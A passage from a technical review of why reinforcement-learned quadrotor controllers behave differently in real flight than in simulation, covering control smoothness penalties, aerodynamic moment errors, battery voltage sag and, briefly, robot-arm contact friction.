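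To remedy this, Mysore and colleagues added two penalties during training. The temporal penalty grows with the difference between the network's commands at successive moments. The spatial penalty grows with the difference between its commands for a state and a slightly altered copy of that state. The table compares the results with those of Neuroflight's best network and a PID controller, the standard conventional rate controller. A PID controller computes its correction from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The roughness score gives more weight to faster oscillations.

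| Controller | Tracking error in flight (deg/s) | Current in flight (A) | Roughness in simulation | Roughness in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.29 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight's best network | 5.19 | 22.87 | 3.23 | 4.3 |
| Temporal penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 0.056 | 1.10 |
| Spatial penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.021 | 0.37 |
| Both penalties | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.021 | 0.16 |

With both penalties, the current fell by 79%, to 40% below the PID controller's. If the battery voltage was about the same, this matches the paper's claim that power consumption fell by almost 80%. But the tracking error rose from 5.19 to 9.28 degrees per second, almost twice that of PID. Mysore and colleagues considered this acceptable for flight, and all ten networks they trained with both penalties were fit to fly.

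The problem was partly visible in simulation, where Neuroflight's network was already about eleven times rougher than PID. In flight it was only a third rougher than in simulation. The simulation measured tracking error but not current or heat, so it didn't measure the harm. The networks trained with both penalties were very smooth in simulation but became about eight times rougher in flight.

The oscillation also occurs when the physics is simple. Mysore and colleagues trained networks on a toy problem in which the network's command moves a point straight to its new position, so the ideal command is the remaining distance to the target. The networks learned a nearly all-or-nothing response and oscillated around the target.

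Adding a filter after training to smooth the signal can make control worse. On the toy problem, some filters caused a slight overshoot and one caused a complete loss of control. Mysore and colleagues explain that a filter makes the system respond differently than it did in training. A smoothing filter also delays the signal, which reduces phase margin, as latency does.

Penalties on changes can also fail, because they allow a motor to run at constant high thrust. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the Low-Level Control of a Quadrotor UAV* (2023) reports that networks trained with both smoothness penalties occasionally produced excessive thrust. The researchers added a penalty for straying from a nominal command, such as the thrust needed to hover. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control* (2025) also uses all three penalties, citing overheating and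 mechanical failure as the reason.

*How to Train your Quadrotor* describes a different remedy for the same drone. Neuroflight added the rewards for accuracy, smoothness and moderate thrust, so a network could offset a poor smoothness score with a good accuracy score. The new method multiplied them, so a poor score on any one scaled down the whole reward. It also gave the network its own previous command as an input. All the resulting networks could fly, with an average error of 4.20 degrees per second and a current of 5.86 amperes, both lower than with PID.

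That comparison may favor the networks, because the researchers tuned the PID controller with a standard recipe but trained the networks directly on the qualities that the tests measured. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) compared learned controllers with a different kind of conventional controller and found that the advantage of learning shrank greatly once both had the same objective, data and advance information about the path.

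Past a certain point, longer training improved the networks' scores in simulation but often made the networks fly the real drone worse. Mysore and colleagues suspect that the networks were adapting to the simulator's peculiarities, so they stopped training early.

They also measured how quickly the simulator and the drone diverge. They replayed the motor signals from 160 half-second pieces of real flight in the simulator, starting each from the drone's true state. After 3 milliseconds, the simulated and real rotation speeds differed by about 3 degrees per second, and the difference kept growing. The network issued about 730 commands per second, so they argue that the simulator has to be accurate for only about 3 milliseconds before the next measurements allow a correction. If they are right, latency also does harm by lengthening this period, and 60 milliseconds of latency would require the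 simulator to be accurate for at least twenty times as long.

### Direct motor control that works

Networks had flown real quadrotors with motor-level commands before the 2022 benchmark. *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a network, trained in simulation, that steadied a drone after someone threw it into the air. According to Molchanov and colleagues, a simple conventional controller helped that network, while their own flew without one.

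*Learning to Fly in Seconds* made these networks much faster to train. Eschmann and colleagues trained a network to command the rotor speeds of a Crazyflie in 18 seconds on a laptop, and made more than 300 real flights with networks trained in different ways. They point out that the rotor-thrust networks in the 2022 benchmark had not transferred to a real quadrotor.

They ran the network on the drone's own small processor, which removed the radio link from the control loop. They also simulated motor lag and gave the network a record of its recent commands, because most real drones can't measure how fast their rotors are turning. If the network has just commanded more thrust and the drone hasn't responded yet, the record lets it account for the coming thrust instead of commanding it again. During training, the critic also received the true rotor speeds from the simulator. They applied random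 forces and torques but did not randomize the drone's physical properties.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Quadcopter Controller* (2024) takes much the same approach for the Crazyflie, with a lag of 0.15 seconds and a record of past commands.

In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) extended direct motor control to many different drones with a single network. They trained 1,000 networks, each for a different simulated quadrotor, and then trained the single network to imitate them all. It has only 2,084 parameters and a memory that carries information from one step to the next. The network adapts to a drone within a fraction of a second, based on how the drone responds to its first few commands. It flew ten real quadrotors, from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, and kept one stable with a mixture of two-bladed and three-bladed propellers.

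The remaining problems were mostly about timing. Errors in the physical parameters hardly affected the transfer, but delays in the flight software and in the estimates of the drone's motion affected it strongly. Some drones that received their velocity from an external camera system bobbed slowly up and down, and Eschmann and colleagues suspected that the readings arrived late. When they delayed the velocity readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds in simulation, the bobbing appeared there too. This is good evidence that late readings were the cause, although other faults might produce a similar motion. It also shows that a network with memory can become dependent on timing, since it estimates the drone's thrust from how the velocity changes after each command.

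Several projects from 2026 build the delays into training. *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* (2026) queues the motor commands and applies each one a fixed number of steps later. *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026) measures and simulates separate delays for the actuators, joint sensors and speed-estimation software of a drone that can tilt its rotors. *E2E-Fly* warns that unmodelled latency often causes rapid oscillations or even complete loss of control, and its developers measured the latency and compensated for it before flight.

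Many teams still have their networks command thrust and body rates. *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026) sends these commands 50 times per second to Betaflight, a widely used flight program with a rate controller, and trains in a simulator with a 40-millisecond command delay. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, use the same interface for a network that keeps learning in flight. Its top speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second in about 100 seconds of flying. They say the interface simplifies learning but depends on a well-tuned rate controller. It also limits how fast the drone can rotate to the maximum the rate controller accepts, which can be lower than the motors could achieve.

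## A quadrotor that overshot its waypoints: unmodelled aerodynamic moments

A network can send its motor commands on time and still fly badly if its model omits some of the moments that turn the drone. *End-to-end Neural Network Based Optimal Quadcopter Control* (Ferede, de Croon and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem on a Parrot Bebop, a small consumer quadrotor. The network ran on the drone and set each rotor's speed directly, without a rate controller. In simulation, it flew around a 3 by 4 metre rectangle and stopped at each corner without overshooting. On the real drone, it lost height on the forward leg, picked up too much speed and flew past the next corner.

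### Forces and moments in the model

A force pushes a drone in some direction, and a moment (another word for torque) turns it. The model calculates both from the four rotor speeds, ω1 to ω4, and from the drone's forward, sideways and downward speeds, vx, vy and vz. The thrust per kilogram of drone is

thrust = kω · (ω1² + ω2² + ω3² + ω4²) + kz · vz · (ω1 + ω2 + ω3 + ω4) + kh · (vx² + vy²)

The first term is the ordinary lift of the rotors, which quadruples when they spin twice as fast. The other two terms add lift when the drone sinks or moves horizontally. Drag in the forward direction is kx · vx · (ω1 + ω2 + ω3 + ω4), so it grows with both the drone's speed and the rotors' speed.

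Pitch is the rotation that tips the nose up or down, and its moment is

pitch moment = kq · (ω1² + ω2² − ω3² − ω4²) + kqv · vx

Rotors 1 and 2 are at the front, so speeding them up raises the nose. The second term is the aerodynamic effect of forward flight, in which the oncoming air also raises the nose. This effect is modelled as proportional to speed. The roll moment has the same form, with left and right rotors in place of front and rear.

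Ferede and colleagues took the Bebop's moments of inertia from an earlier study and fitted all the other coefficients to flight data. They also included motor lag with a time constant of 0.06 seconds. The model was therefore specific to this drone and already included some aerodynamic effects.

### A small error on held-out data

The network learned by imitating 100,000 trajectories that a numerical solver had computed. Each trajectory brought the modelled drone to a hover at a target, starting up to 5 metres away along each horizontal axis and tilted by up to 40 degrees. Each also used as little energy as possible, with "energy" defined as the squared motor commands added up over time, not the battery's actual output.

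The team trained the network on 90,000 of these trajectories and tested it on the other 10,000. With commands scaled from 0 to 1, the mean squared test error was about 0.0003. The square root of that is about 0.017, so a typical command was off by about 1.7% of the range from 5,000 to 10,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), or just under 90 rpm.

This number measures only how well the network copies the solver. The held-out trajectories and the simulator use the same equations as the training trajectories, so neither the error nor the simulated flights can reveal a mistake in those equations.

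### What happened in flight

Ferede and colleagues flew ten laps in simulation and ten in a laboratory with motion-capture cameras, moving the target to the next corner every four seconds. The simulated laps almost overlapped, while the real laps were more spread out and bulged in the forward direction.

Too much tilt probably caused both the loss of height and the extra speed. A drone tilted forward by 20 degrees, with just enough thrust to hold its height, accelerates forward at about 3.6 metres per second squared. If something tips it to 30 degrees and the thrust stays the same, the forward acceleration rises to 5.2 metres per second squared, and the drone also accelerates downward at 0.8. It then reaches the corner too low and moving too fast to stop.

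### Finding the missing moment

To find out what was tipping the drone, the team compared the moment it experienced with the moment the model predicted. A gyroscope measures the rotation rate Ω, and the change in Ω from one moment to the next gives the angular acceleration. The total moment on the drone is then

measured moment = I · dΩ/dt + Ω × (I · Ω)

where I is the moment of inertia, which is how hard the drone is to rotate about each axis. The last term accounts for the way rotation about two axes at once produces a moment about the third. For pitch alone, I is 0.00124 kg·m², so an angular acceleration of 10 radians per second squared means a moment of about 0.012 newton-metres.

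The next step is to put the measured rotor speeds and velocity into the model's equations and subtract the result:

missing moment = measured moment − modelled moment

Ferede and colleagues did this for a forward leg, after smoothing the gyroscope signal. They found a slowly changing pitch moment that was mostly negative (nose-down). In the model, forward flight raises the nose, so the real drone was getting either a weaker nose-up moment than predicted or an additional nose-down one, either of which would explain the dive.

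The team later trained with extra pitch moments of up to 0.04 newton-metres. Unopposed, a moment that small would tip the Bebop by about 9 degrees in a tenth of a second. To cancel it near hover, according to the model's coefficients, the front rotors would have to spin about 550 rpm faster and the rear rotors 550 rpm slower, a change about six times the network's typical imitation error. The network responds to the tilt only after it appears, and it has no memory, so it cannot learn that every forward leg needs the same correction.

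The subtraction shows how large the model's error is but not what causes it. Ferede and colleagues describe the effects as aerodynamic, which is plausible in forward flight. But a slightly nose-heavy drone, a wrong inertia value or a bending frame would also leave a moment unexplained, and some of the same researchers later described the Bebop's frame as notably flexible. Ferede and colleagues didn't run a test to separate these causes.

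### Giving the network the missing moment

The repair doesn't depend on the cause. Ferede and colleagues added a constant extra moment to the model, with a different value for each trajectory, and had the solver compute another 100,000 trajectories. They then trained a second network that also took the extra roll, pitch and yaw moments as inputs. In flight, the drone repeated the subtraction continuously and passed the result to the network. When the network receives a nose-down moment, it can speed up the front rotors before the nose drops.

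With this network, the real laps no longer bulged forward, and the overshoot on the forward leg was much smaller. This supports the diagnosis better than the subtraction alone does, because supplying the missing moment removed most of the fault.

After the repair, arrival time and energy use were still well above their simulated values, which Ferede and colleagues attribute to other unmodelled effects. The repair also has weaknesses. The drone has to smooth the gyroscope signal in flight with a filter that removes changes faster than about 8 cycles per second. A filter of this type delays slow signals by about 28 milliseconds, so the network always receives a slightly old estimate of the aerodynamic moment. The network also treats that moment as constant until the drone reaches the target, but on a 4-metre leg it changes as the drone speeds up and then brakes. The method needs rotor-speed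 sensors, which most drones lack.

A network with the extra inputs completed four laps despite a large constant disturbance. The team hung a weight on the left side of the drone, which produced a roll moment of 0.06 newton-metres, more than the 0.04 they give as the limit in training. Without the weight, the fastest run by a conventional controller following a precomputed path beat the network, though it used more energy. With the weight, the network was faster than all the conventional runs, and the conventional controller crashed when the team sped up its path by 5%.

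### Flying for time instead of energy

An energy-optimal flight rarely pushes the motors to their limits, which leaves spare thrust for corrections, whereas a time-optimal flight always keeps at least one motor at its limit. In *Guidance & Control Networks for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight*, Origer, De Wagter and colleagues (2023) moved the Bebop networks gradually from saving energy to saving time. The typical imitation error rose from about 1% of the command range to about 8%, because time-optimal commands jump abruptly between minimum and maximum. Close to time-optimal flight, the networks had trouble staying stable even in a simulator that matched their training model exactly.

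In real flights, the rotors also couldn't reach the 12,000 rpm that the networks commanded; their true limit was about 11,300. If a network assumes more thrust than the drone has, the drone will brake too late, and at 10 metres per second a delay of a tenth of a second carries it a metre too far. Origer and colleagues therefore wrote a program that compares the expected rotor speeds with the measured ones and lowers the assumed limit. In one flight it found the correct limit within 0.2 seconds of the start. But they were surprised to find that the drone could still fly when the network's assumed limit was 1,000 rpm too high, and they concluded that this was not the most critical part of the gap between simulation and reality. The real flights they show for this comparison gave energy and time equal weight, so a wrong limit may matter more when the drone flies as fast as it can.

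Ferede, De Wagter and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight*, then trained a network to fly the Bebop purely for speed. They corrected the model with two small neural networks, trained on flight data, that predicted the thrust and moments its equations missed. As before, the drone estimated the remaining error in flight and passed it to the controller. For comparison, they trained another controller that commanded thrust and body rates, which a rate controller converted into motor commands. Each controller made five flights of six laps through four gates.

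| What the network commanded | Simulated time (s) | Average real time (s) | Range of real times (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotor speeds | 15.75 | 17.35 | 17.09 to 17.52 |
| Thrust and body rates | 17.14 | 17.40 | 17.26 to 17.58 |

The rotor-speed network was 1.60 seconds (10%) slower in reality than in simulation, while the other network was 0.26 seconds (1.5%) slower. This cut the rotor-speed network's lead from 1.39 seconds to 0.05, which is less than the variation between repeat flights. It had a clear advantage only on the first lap, which started from a hover. All five of its first laps were faster than any of the other network's. Part of its lead in simulation also came from limits the team had set on the thrust and rotation speeds that the other network could request, to keep the rate controller stable.

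In the fastest real flight, Ferede and colleagues found that the rotor speeds differed from those predicted by the model of motor lag, which they suggest may explain the lost time. Neither correction could have removed this error, because both deal with the step from rotor speed to thrust and moment, and the drone's estimate starts from the measured rotor speeds. If a rotor spins up more slowly than the model predicts, the estimated moment error can still be zero. The two Bebop studies from earlier in 2023 give different time constants for the same drone's motors, 0.06 and 0.03 seconds, so the lag was probably not well known.

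The team named changes in battery voltage and in maximum rotor speed as other mismatches that a drone could identify in flight.

### A drone that recovered better than its simulation

Unmodelled aerodynamics can also help. *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* used a deliberately simple simulator with four thrust forces and no drag. The researchers threw the real drone into the air almost upside down, at about 5 metres per second, and switched on the controller as the drone began to fall. They then simulated each throw from its recorded launch state, using the same network. The real drone was more stable than the simulated one.

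The researchers believe that air drag and gyroscopic effects, which the simulator lacked, steadied the drone. Drag is a plausible explanation because it slows a tumbling drone, which helps the controller steady it. The gyroscopic explanation is harder to judge because half of a quadrotor's rotors spin in each direction, so their gyroscopic effects largely cancel. The researchers didn't add either effect to the simulator to see whether the difference disappeared, so their explanation has less support than the one for the Bebop's overshoot.

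The same network did less well at ordinary flying. It followed waypoints around a 1-metre square less accurately than conventional controllers do, which the researchers attribute to disturbances that were missing from training. They also noticed that the real motors sped up quickly but slowed down much more gradually, and that the airflow changed near the floor. The simulator without drag therefore underestimated performance in one manoeuvre and overestimated it in another, so leaving drag out does not reliably make predictions conservative.

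### Aerodynamic errors at racing speed

The Bebop flew slowly compared with a racing drone. According to *NeuroBEM* (2021), aerodynamic effects are insignificant at low speed but become the largest source of error in quadrotor models during fast or agile flight. *NeuroBEM* combined a physical theory of propeller blades with a neural network trained on flights of up to 65 kilometres per hour, and its prediction errors were half those of existing models. Collecting such data is expensive. The *Nonlinear System Identification Nano-drone Benchmark* (2025) says that the detailed aerodynamic studies of larger quadrotors relied on a wind tunnel or a very large motion-capture hall.

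Randomizing the model takes less work. *One Net to Rule Them All* (Ferede, Blaha and colleagues, 2025) trained networks for two racing drones, with 3-inch and 5-inch propellers, using coefficients fitted to each drone. It varied the coefficients by 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% during training and counted how many gates each network passed in 12 seconds. The real-world counts come from three flights per network.

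| Randomization | 3-inch, simulated | 3-inch, real | 5-inch, simulated | 5-inch, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 5 to 7 | 59 to 60 | 8 to 13 |
| 10% | 46 | 38 to 39 | 58 | 46 to 47 |
| 20% | 43 | 35 to 36 | 58 | 48 to 49 |
| 30% | 41 | 37 | 48 | 41 to 42 |

Networks trained without randomization scored best or joint best in simulation but failed on the real drones. A variation of 10% was enough to keep the real drones on the track, although they still passed 15% to 20% fewer gates than in simulation. More randomization narrowed the gap, mainly by making the simulated drone slower.

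The experiment doesn't show how much of the failure was aerodynamic, because the team varied the motor constants along with everything else. But the team varied each rotor's coefficients separately, so many of the simulated drones tended to pitch or roll on their own. Training on these drones probably prepares a network for an unmodelled moment without anyone having to estimate it. The random torques that Eschmann and colleagues applied when training their Crazyflie networks may have had a similar effect.

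In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) used direct motor control at speeds up to 28 metres per second, or about 100 kilometres per hour. Their drone won a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 and beat three human world champions. For these speeds they added a drag term that grows with the square of the speed. With their coefficient, this term slows a drone flying nose-first by 0.04 metres per second squared at 3 metres per second, and by 3.2 metres per second squared at 28. They also added gyroscopic terms, because a battery at the front and a computer at the rear made rotation about one axis cause rotation about another. They measured these terms by removing the propellers, throwing the drone so that it spun, and reading its gyroscope.

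On the fastest lap, the measured forces, moments and rotor speeds still differed substantially from the improved model's predictions, at times by more than the 30% variation that the team used to test its networks in simulation. The drone finished the lap anyway, which Bahnam and colleagues attribute to the heavy randomization in training. However, only a completed lap can be the fastest, so this one can't show how often such large errors end in a crash.

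Simulated lap times were close to the real ones, but simulated crash rates predicted the real rates less well because the simulator did not accurately model errors in the drone's camera-based position estimates. One network crashed the drone in two of seven flights after accelerations exceeded the accelerometer's 16 g range. The team then had the drone use the model's predicted acceleration whenever it differed too much from the sensor's reading. The next three flights succeeded, even though the model was too inaccurate to predict the forces of a fast lap.

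Ren and colleagues let the correction vary during a manoeuvre, which the Bebop's constant-moment method could not do. Their method learns a function that predicts the model's error from the drone's current position, velocity, tilt and command. In simulation, correcting both acceleration and rotation gave more accurate flight than correcting acceleration alone, and the difference grew with speed. They give aerodynamic drag moments as an example of what the acceleration-only version misses. In a simulated wind of 5 metres per second, a network without any learned correction could not exceed 4.7 metres per second, while the full method reached 6.8.

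On the real drone, the researchers clipped the propeller tips and added a 60-gram weight to the 192-gram frame, and a single update of the network removed most of the resulting tracking error. Each update takes about nine seconds to compute, whereas the Bebop could estimate a new moment in a fraction of a second. The learned correction can account for an error that depends on how the drone is flying, but a two-second gust ends before an update can finish.

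## A small racing quadrotor: battery voltage sag

A drone's battery voltage falls as the battery drains, and it also drops whenever the motors draw a heavy current. Both effects reduce the maximum thrust, so a turn that is possible at the start of a flight may be impossible a minute later. In *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight*, Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren (2026) built a battery model into the training simulator for a 38-gram quadrotor, the Crazyflie Brushless, and then flew the trained networks. In races, the real lap times were within about 0.1 seconds of the simulated ones. On the fastest circle they tried, the drone strayed further from its path than the simulator had predicted. None of the 27 races ended in a crash, so the failure was a loss of performance, and the battery may not have been the main reason for it.

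### From voltage to thrust

A spinning motor generates a voltage, the back-EMF, that opposes the battery's voltage. The motor speeds up until the remaining voltage drives just enough current to overcome the drag on the propeller. When the battery voltage is lower, the motor reaches that balance at a lower speed. *Battery-Aware Predictive Trajectory Planning and Control for Multirotors Under Disturbances* (2026), which deals with conventional control, uses the term "rotor-speed reserve" for the gap between the available and requested speeds.

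The drone's electronics control each motor by switching its supply on and off very quickly. The duty is the fraction of the time that the supply is on, so the motor receives an average voltage of duty times battery voltage. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues fixed the drone in place, recorded how fast its rotors turned at different duties and voltages, and fitted this law:

steady rotor speed = 880.35 · (u · V)^0.802

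The speed is in radians per second, u is the duty (from 0 to 1), and V is the voltage at the battery's terminals. The rotor approaches this speed with a lag of 50 milliseconds.

At full duty, u is 1. A battery at 4.2 volts gives 2,783 radians per second and one at 3.5 volts gives 2,404, which is 14% slower. Thrust rises roughly with the square of rotor speed, so the ratio of the two thrusts is

(2404 / 2783)² ≈ 0.75

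The drone has lost about a quarter of its maximum thrust. (The simulator used a measured thrust curve instead of an exact square, so its figure would differ slightly.)

The battery model starts from 4.2 volts and subtracts a term for the charge used and several terms for the recent load on the motors. Some of the load terms respond within a tenth of a second, one takes several seconds, and another adds a brief extra dip when the load rises suddenly. With the fitted coefficients, running all four motors at full duty would pull a fresh battery down to about 3.6 volts within seconds. Draining the battery at the same load for 100 seconds would remove only another 0.28 volts. Most of the voltage drop in a short race therefore comes from the load rather than the charge used, and the drop is largest when the drone needs the most thrust.

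### What the firmware can correct

The drone's firmware measures the battery voltage and raises the duty as the voltage falls. Suppose a rotor needs an average of 3.0 volts. The firmware sets a duty of 71% when the battery is at 4.2 volts and 86% when it is at 3.5, so the rotor turns at the same speed in both cases. If the rotor needs 3.7 volts, the duty is 88% at 4.2 volts but would have to be 106% at 3.5. The motor then saturates, running at full duty but producing less thrust than the controller requested.

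The correction also comes slightly late, because the firmware smooths its voltage measurement over about 0.2 seconds. If the voltage suddenly falls from 4.0 to 3.7 volts, the firmware at first still sets the duty for 4.0 volts. Under the fitted law, thrust moves towards a value about 12% too low until the smoothed measurement catches up.

Turning makes saturation more likely because the drone rotates by running some motors harder than others. Suppose a sharp turn requires motor duties of 110%, 90%, 80% and 60%. The firmware subtracts the excess 10 percentage points from every motor's duty, leaving 100%, 80%, 70% and 50%. The differences between the duties stay the same, so the drone still rotates roughly as commanded, but its total thrust is about 18% less than commanded. Limiting only the overloaded motor would have reduced thrust by about 5% but weakened the rotation.

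A low limit on thrust commands leaves room for these corrections, but it also rules out thrust that the drone could often have used. The difference between the thrust a manoeuvre needs and the most the motors can deliver is called headroom.

### Three policies on the same drone

Sánchez Roncero and colleagues compared three kinds of policy. All three command total thrust and body rates, and the firmware's rate controller drives the individual motors.

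- Stock keeps the default limit and can request up to 0.73 newtons of thrust, about twice the drone's weight.
- High can request up to 0.92 newtons, about two and a half times the weight.
- High-V has the same limit as High and also receives the battery voltage, smoothed over 10 seconds.

All three policies were trained with the battery model, at starting voltages from 3.45 to 4.20 volts. The study can therefore test whether a higher limit and a voltage reading help, but not how much harm leaving sag out of the simulator would do, because no policy was trained with a constant voltage.

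The team trained each version three times from different random seeds. They kept only policies that, at each of three battery voltages, failed in fewer than 1% of simulated runs and left the flight area in fewer than 1%. From these, they picked the most accurate or fastest to fly on the real drone. They tested the policies in simulation but did not formally verify them.

In the circle test, the drone had to follow a point moving around a circle with a radius of 1 metre, at a fixed speed, for 20 seconds. The team trained separate policies for three speeds and made 50 flights. Ignoring drag and attitude corrections, the thrust needed to stay on the circle is

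thrust = m · √(g² + (v² / r)²)

where m is the drone's mass, g is gravity, v is the speed and r is the radius. This comes to 0.57 newtons at 3.36 metres per second, 0.67 at 3.84 and 0.73 at 4.08. At the highest speed, Stock's limit left it no headroom at all.

The course had twelve gates in an area of 4.8 by 4 metres. Each version flew six four-lap races and three twenty-lap races. The gates were virtual, so clipping one could not bring the drone down.

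| Test on the real drone | Stock | High | High-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle at 3.36 m/s, average error (cm) | about 4 | about 4 | about 4 |
| Circle at 3.84 m/s, average error (cm) | 14.26 | 8.53 | 7.23 |
| Four-lap race (s) | 21.30 | 20.07 | 19.26 |
| Twenty-lap race (s) | 106.22 | 99.76 | 95.24 |

On the slow circle, the extra thrust made no difference. At 3.84 metres per second, High-V's error was about half Stock's, and roughly four fifths of that improvement came from the higher limit. The voltage reading mattered more in the long races, where it accounted for about two fifths of the time saved.

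The benefit of the voltage reading is less certain than that of the higher limit. High-V beat High by only 1.3 centimetres on the circle, and each average comes from one trained policy and five or six flights. But the team also checked in simulation that the policies were using the voltage. A policy trained with a constant 3.95 volts as its extra input did about as well as High, so having an extra input doesn't by itself explain the gain. When the team gave High-V a voltage recording from a weak battery while the simulated battery was full, its circle tracking got much worse. In racing, a recording from a full battery made it 1.84% slower when the simulated battery was weak, while a weak-battery recording with a full battery had almost no effect on average.

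The battery's state also mattered to the critic, which predicts future reward during training. In the simulated races, critics for Stock and High explained less than a fifth of the variation in reward without the battery's state as an input, and more than four fifths with it.

Draining the battery did not noticeably slow the real drone. Excluding the standing start, High-V averaged 4.76 seconds per lap in the twenty-lap races and 4.81 in the four-lap races. The two versions without a voltage reading were also no slower in the twenty-lap races. A slowdown in the last few laps might not show in the averages, but it can't have been large.

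### The fastest circle

The circle at 4.08 metres per second was a stress test. High-V was still the most accurate, but High, despite its higher limit, was less accurate than Stock. The simulator underestimated the error, even when the team excluded the first 1.5 seconds, when the drone gets up to speed, from both the real and simulated results.

Errors in the battery model seem too small to explain this. The team tested the model on flights they had not used to fit its term for sudden loads. Its typical error was 32 millivolts, and under heavy load 95% of its errors were below 84 millivolts. At full duty and around 3.6 volts, an 84-millivolt error changes the thrust by less than 4%. The true accuracy may be a little worse, because the team chose the model's form using the same set of flights.

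They then replayed High's flights to compare the real drone with the simulated one. The voltages were similar, and the motors delivered a similar share of the commanded force. But the real drone's motors saturated more often, even though the policy commanded less total thrust. Together, these results suggest that the extra saturation came from uneven motor commands, such as attitude corrections, which can push one motor to its limit while the others remain below theirs.

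Part of the reason may be that the team raised the limit by increasing a scaling factor in the firmware by 25%. This factor applies to the rate controller's corrections as well as to the total thrust, so High's attitude corrections were 25% stronger than Stock's for the same error. This can't be the whole explanation, because High-V used the same factor and tracked the circle best.

Sánchez Roncero and colleagues list three other possible contributors: errors in the estimates of the drone's motion, the recent history of the rate controller, and moments that depend on the manoeuvre, like the one that tipped the Bebop forward. They did not test these separately, so the cause is unsettled. The policy they picked for High at this speed may also have been poor. They chose it from only three training runs, relying on the simulator that then underestimated the error.

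The race replays show that an accurate motor model does not guarantee accurate performance predictions. When the team fed the recorded commands into the motor model, the predicted rotor speeds were off by 2.3% to 3.6% on average, or roughly 5% to 7% in thrust. The electrical predictions were best for Stock, but the lap-time predictions were best for High-V.

### Batteries in Swift and SkyDreamer

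Swift was the first autonomous drone to race at the level of human champions, winning 15 of 25 races against three human champions (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023, *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*). Its motor electronics do not measure and correct the rotor speed, so the same motor command produces less thrust on a weaker battery. The simulator calculates the battery voltage from the power that the rotors draw, which grows with the cube of their speed. It then calculates the steady rotor speed from the voltage and the motor command. When a motor saturates, the simulator scales down all four motor signals, as the firmware does, so that the drone can still rotate as commanded.

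Swift's policy receives the drone's estimated motion, the position of the next gate and its own previous command, but not the battery's voltage, so it can respond to a weak battery only after the drone has started to move differently. Swift lost ten races. It hit its opponent in four, hit a gate in four and was slower in two. Kaufmann and colleagues don't blame the battery for any of these losses. Their experiments don't isolate the battery model, so we don't know how much the model contributed to Swift's success.

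*SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) describes a racing network that estimates the battery's effect during flight. The network takes simplified camera images, body rates and measured rotor speeds, and commands the four motors directly, with no rate controller in between. It has a memory, and during training it learned to estimate the properties of the drone it was flying, including the maximum rotor speed. In simulation, this estimate settled within about a second.

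On one real flight, the battery drained so far that the maximum rotor speed fell from 3,200 to 2,200 radians per second. In training, the maximum was between 2,480 and 3,720 and stayed constant during each simulated flight. The network's estimate of the maximum still followed the fall, and the drone adjusted its path and finished all five laps, each with an inverted loop.

A fall of that size removes more than half of the maximum thrust. But this drone had far more spare thrust than the Crazyflie. According to the coefficients in its simulator, it could produce about 6.5 times its weight in thrust at the start of the flight and about 3 times at the end. The Crazyflie's policies could request only 2 to 2.5 times its weight to begin with. The flight shows that the network can track a failing battery, but it is a single flight, and Verraest and colleagues did not compare the network with one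 that lacked the estimate, so much of the success may be due to the spare thrust.

Randomization may be enough to handle sag on shorter flights. For *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede and colleagues flew each network three times, the first on a full battery and the last on a nearly empty one. On the 3-inch drone, the network trained with 10% randomization passed 39, 39 and 38 gates. The networks trained without randomization failed even on a full battery, so sag did not cause their failure. Bahnam and colleagues varied the maximum rotor speed by 15% to 40% when training the networks for their race in Abu Dhabi, using the narrowest range for the fastest network. They attribute their crashes to several causes, including an overloaded accelerometer, camera faults and a collision with another drone, but not to the battery.

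### Has sag crashed a learned controller?

There appears to be no published flight in which voltage sag clearly crashed a learned controller that had done well in simulation. The closest report is *Low Level Control of a Quadrotor with Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Lambert, Drew and colleagues (2019). They used a neural network to predict how an earlier Crazyflie would respond to many random motor commands, then sent it the command with the best predicted result. In an appendix, they note that the drone becomes uncontrollable at low battery voltage, both with this method and with a conventional PID controller.

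That loss of control was not a transfer failure, because Lambert and colleagues trained the network on about three minutes of real flight data and used no simulator of the drone. The conventional controller failed too, so the drone probably no longer had enough thrust for any controller to work.

In theory, battery sag can easily cause a crash. Origer and colleagues calculated the fastest possible landing for a Bebop hovering at 5 metres. The drone should brake at full thrust from the last possible moment, so if its controller overestimates the maximum rotor speed at all, it will brake too late and hit the ground. On the real Bebop, however, the maximum fell by only about 1 revolution per minute each second as the battery drained, or about 360 revolutions per minute (3% of the maximum) over a six-minute flight. The drone had already survived larger errors in less aggressive flight.

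Researchers also avoid running their machines on weak batteries, which may be one reason such crashes are missing from the literature. Stocco and colleagues, for example, took this precaution with their small car.

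## Robot arms and hands: contact friction

Unlike the cars and drones in the earlier cases, which were supposed to avoid contact, a robot arm that pushes or assembles objects has to touch them, and friction at the points of contact is hard to simulate. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained networks in a simulator to push a puck across a table with a Fetch robot arm. A network trained on a single version of the simulator failed all ten attempts on the real arm. The best network, trained on many versions, succeeded in 25 of 28 real attempts, nearly the same rate as in simulation.

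All the networks in this section were simulation-tested, but one of them, on a KUKA arm, imitates a controller that comes with a proof.

### Sticking and sliding

When two surfaces touch, part of the contact force pushes them apart (the normal force, N) and part acts along the surface (the friction force, F). Coulomb's law limits the friction:

|F| ≤ μ · N

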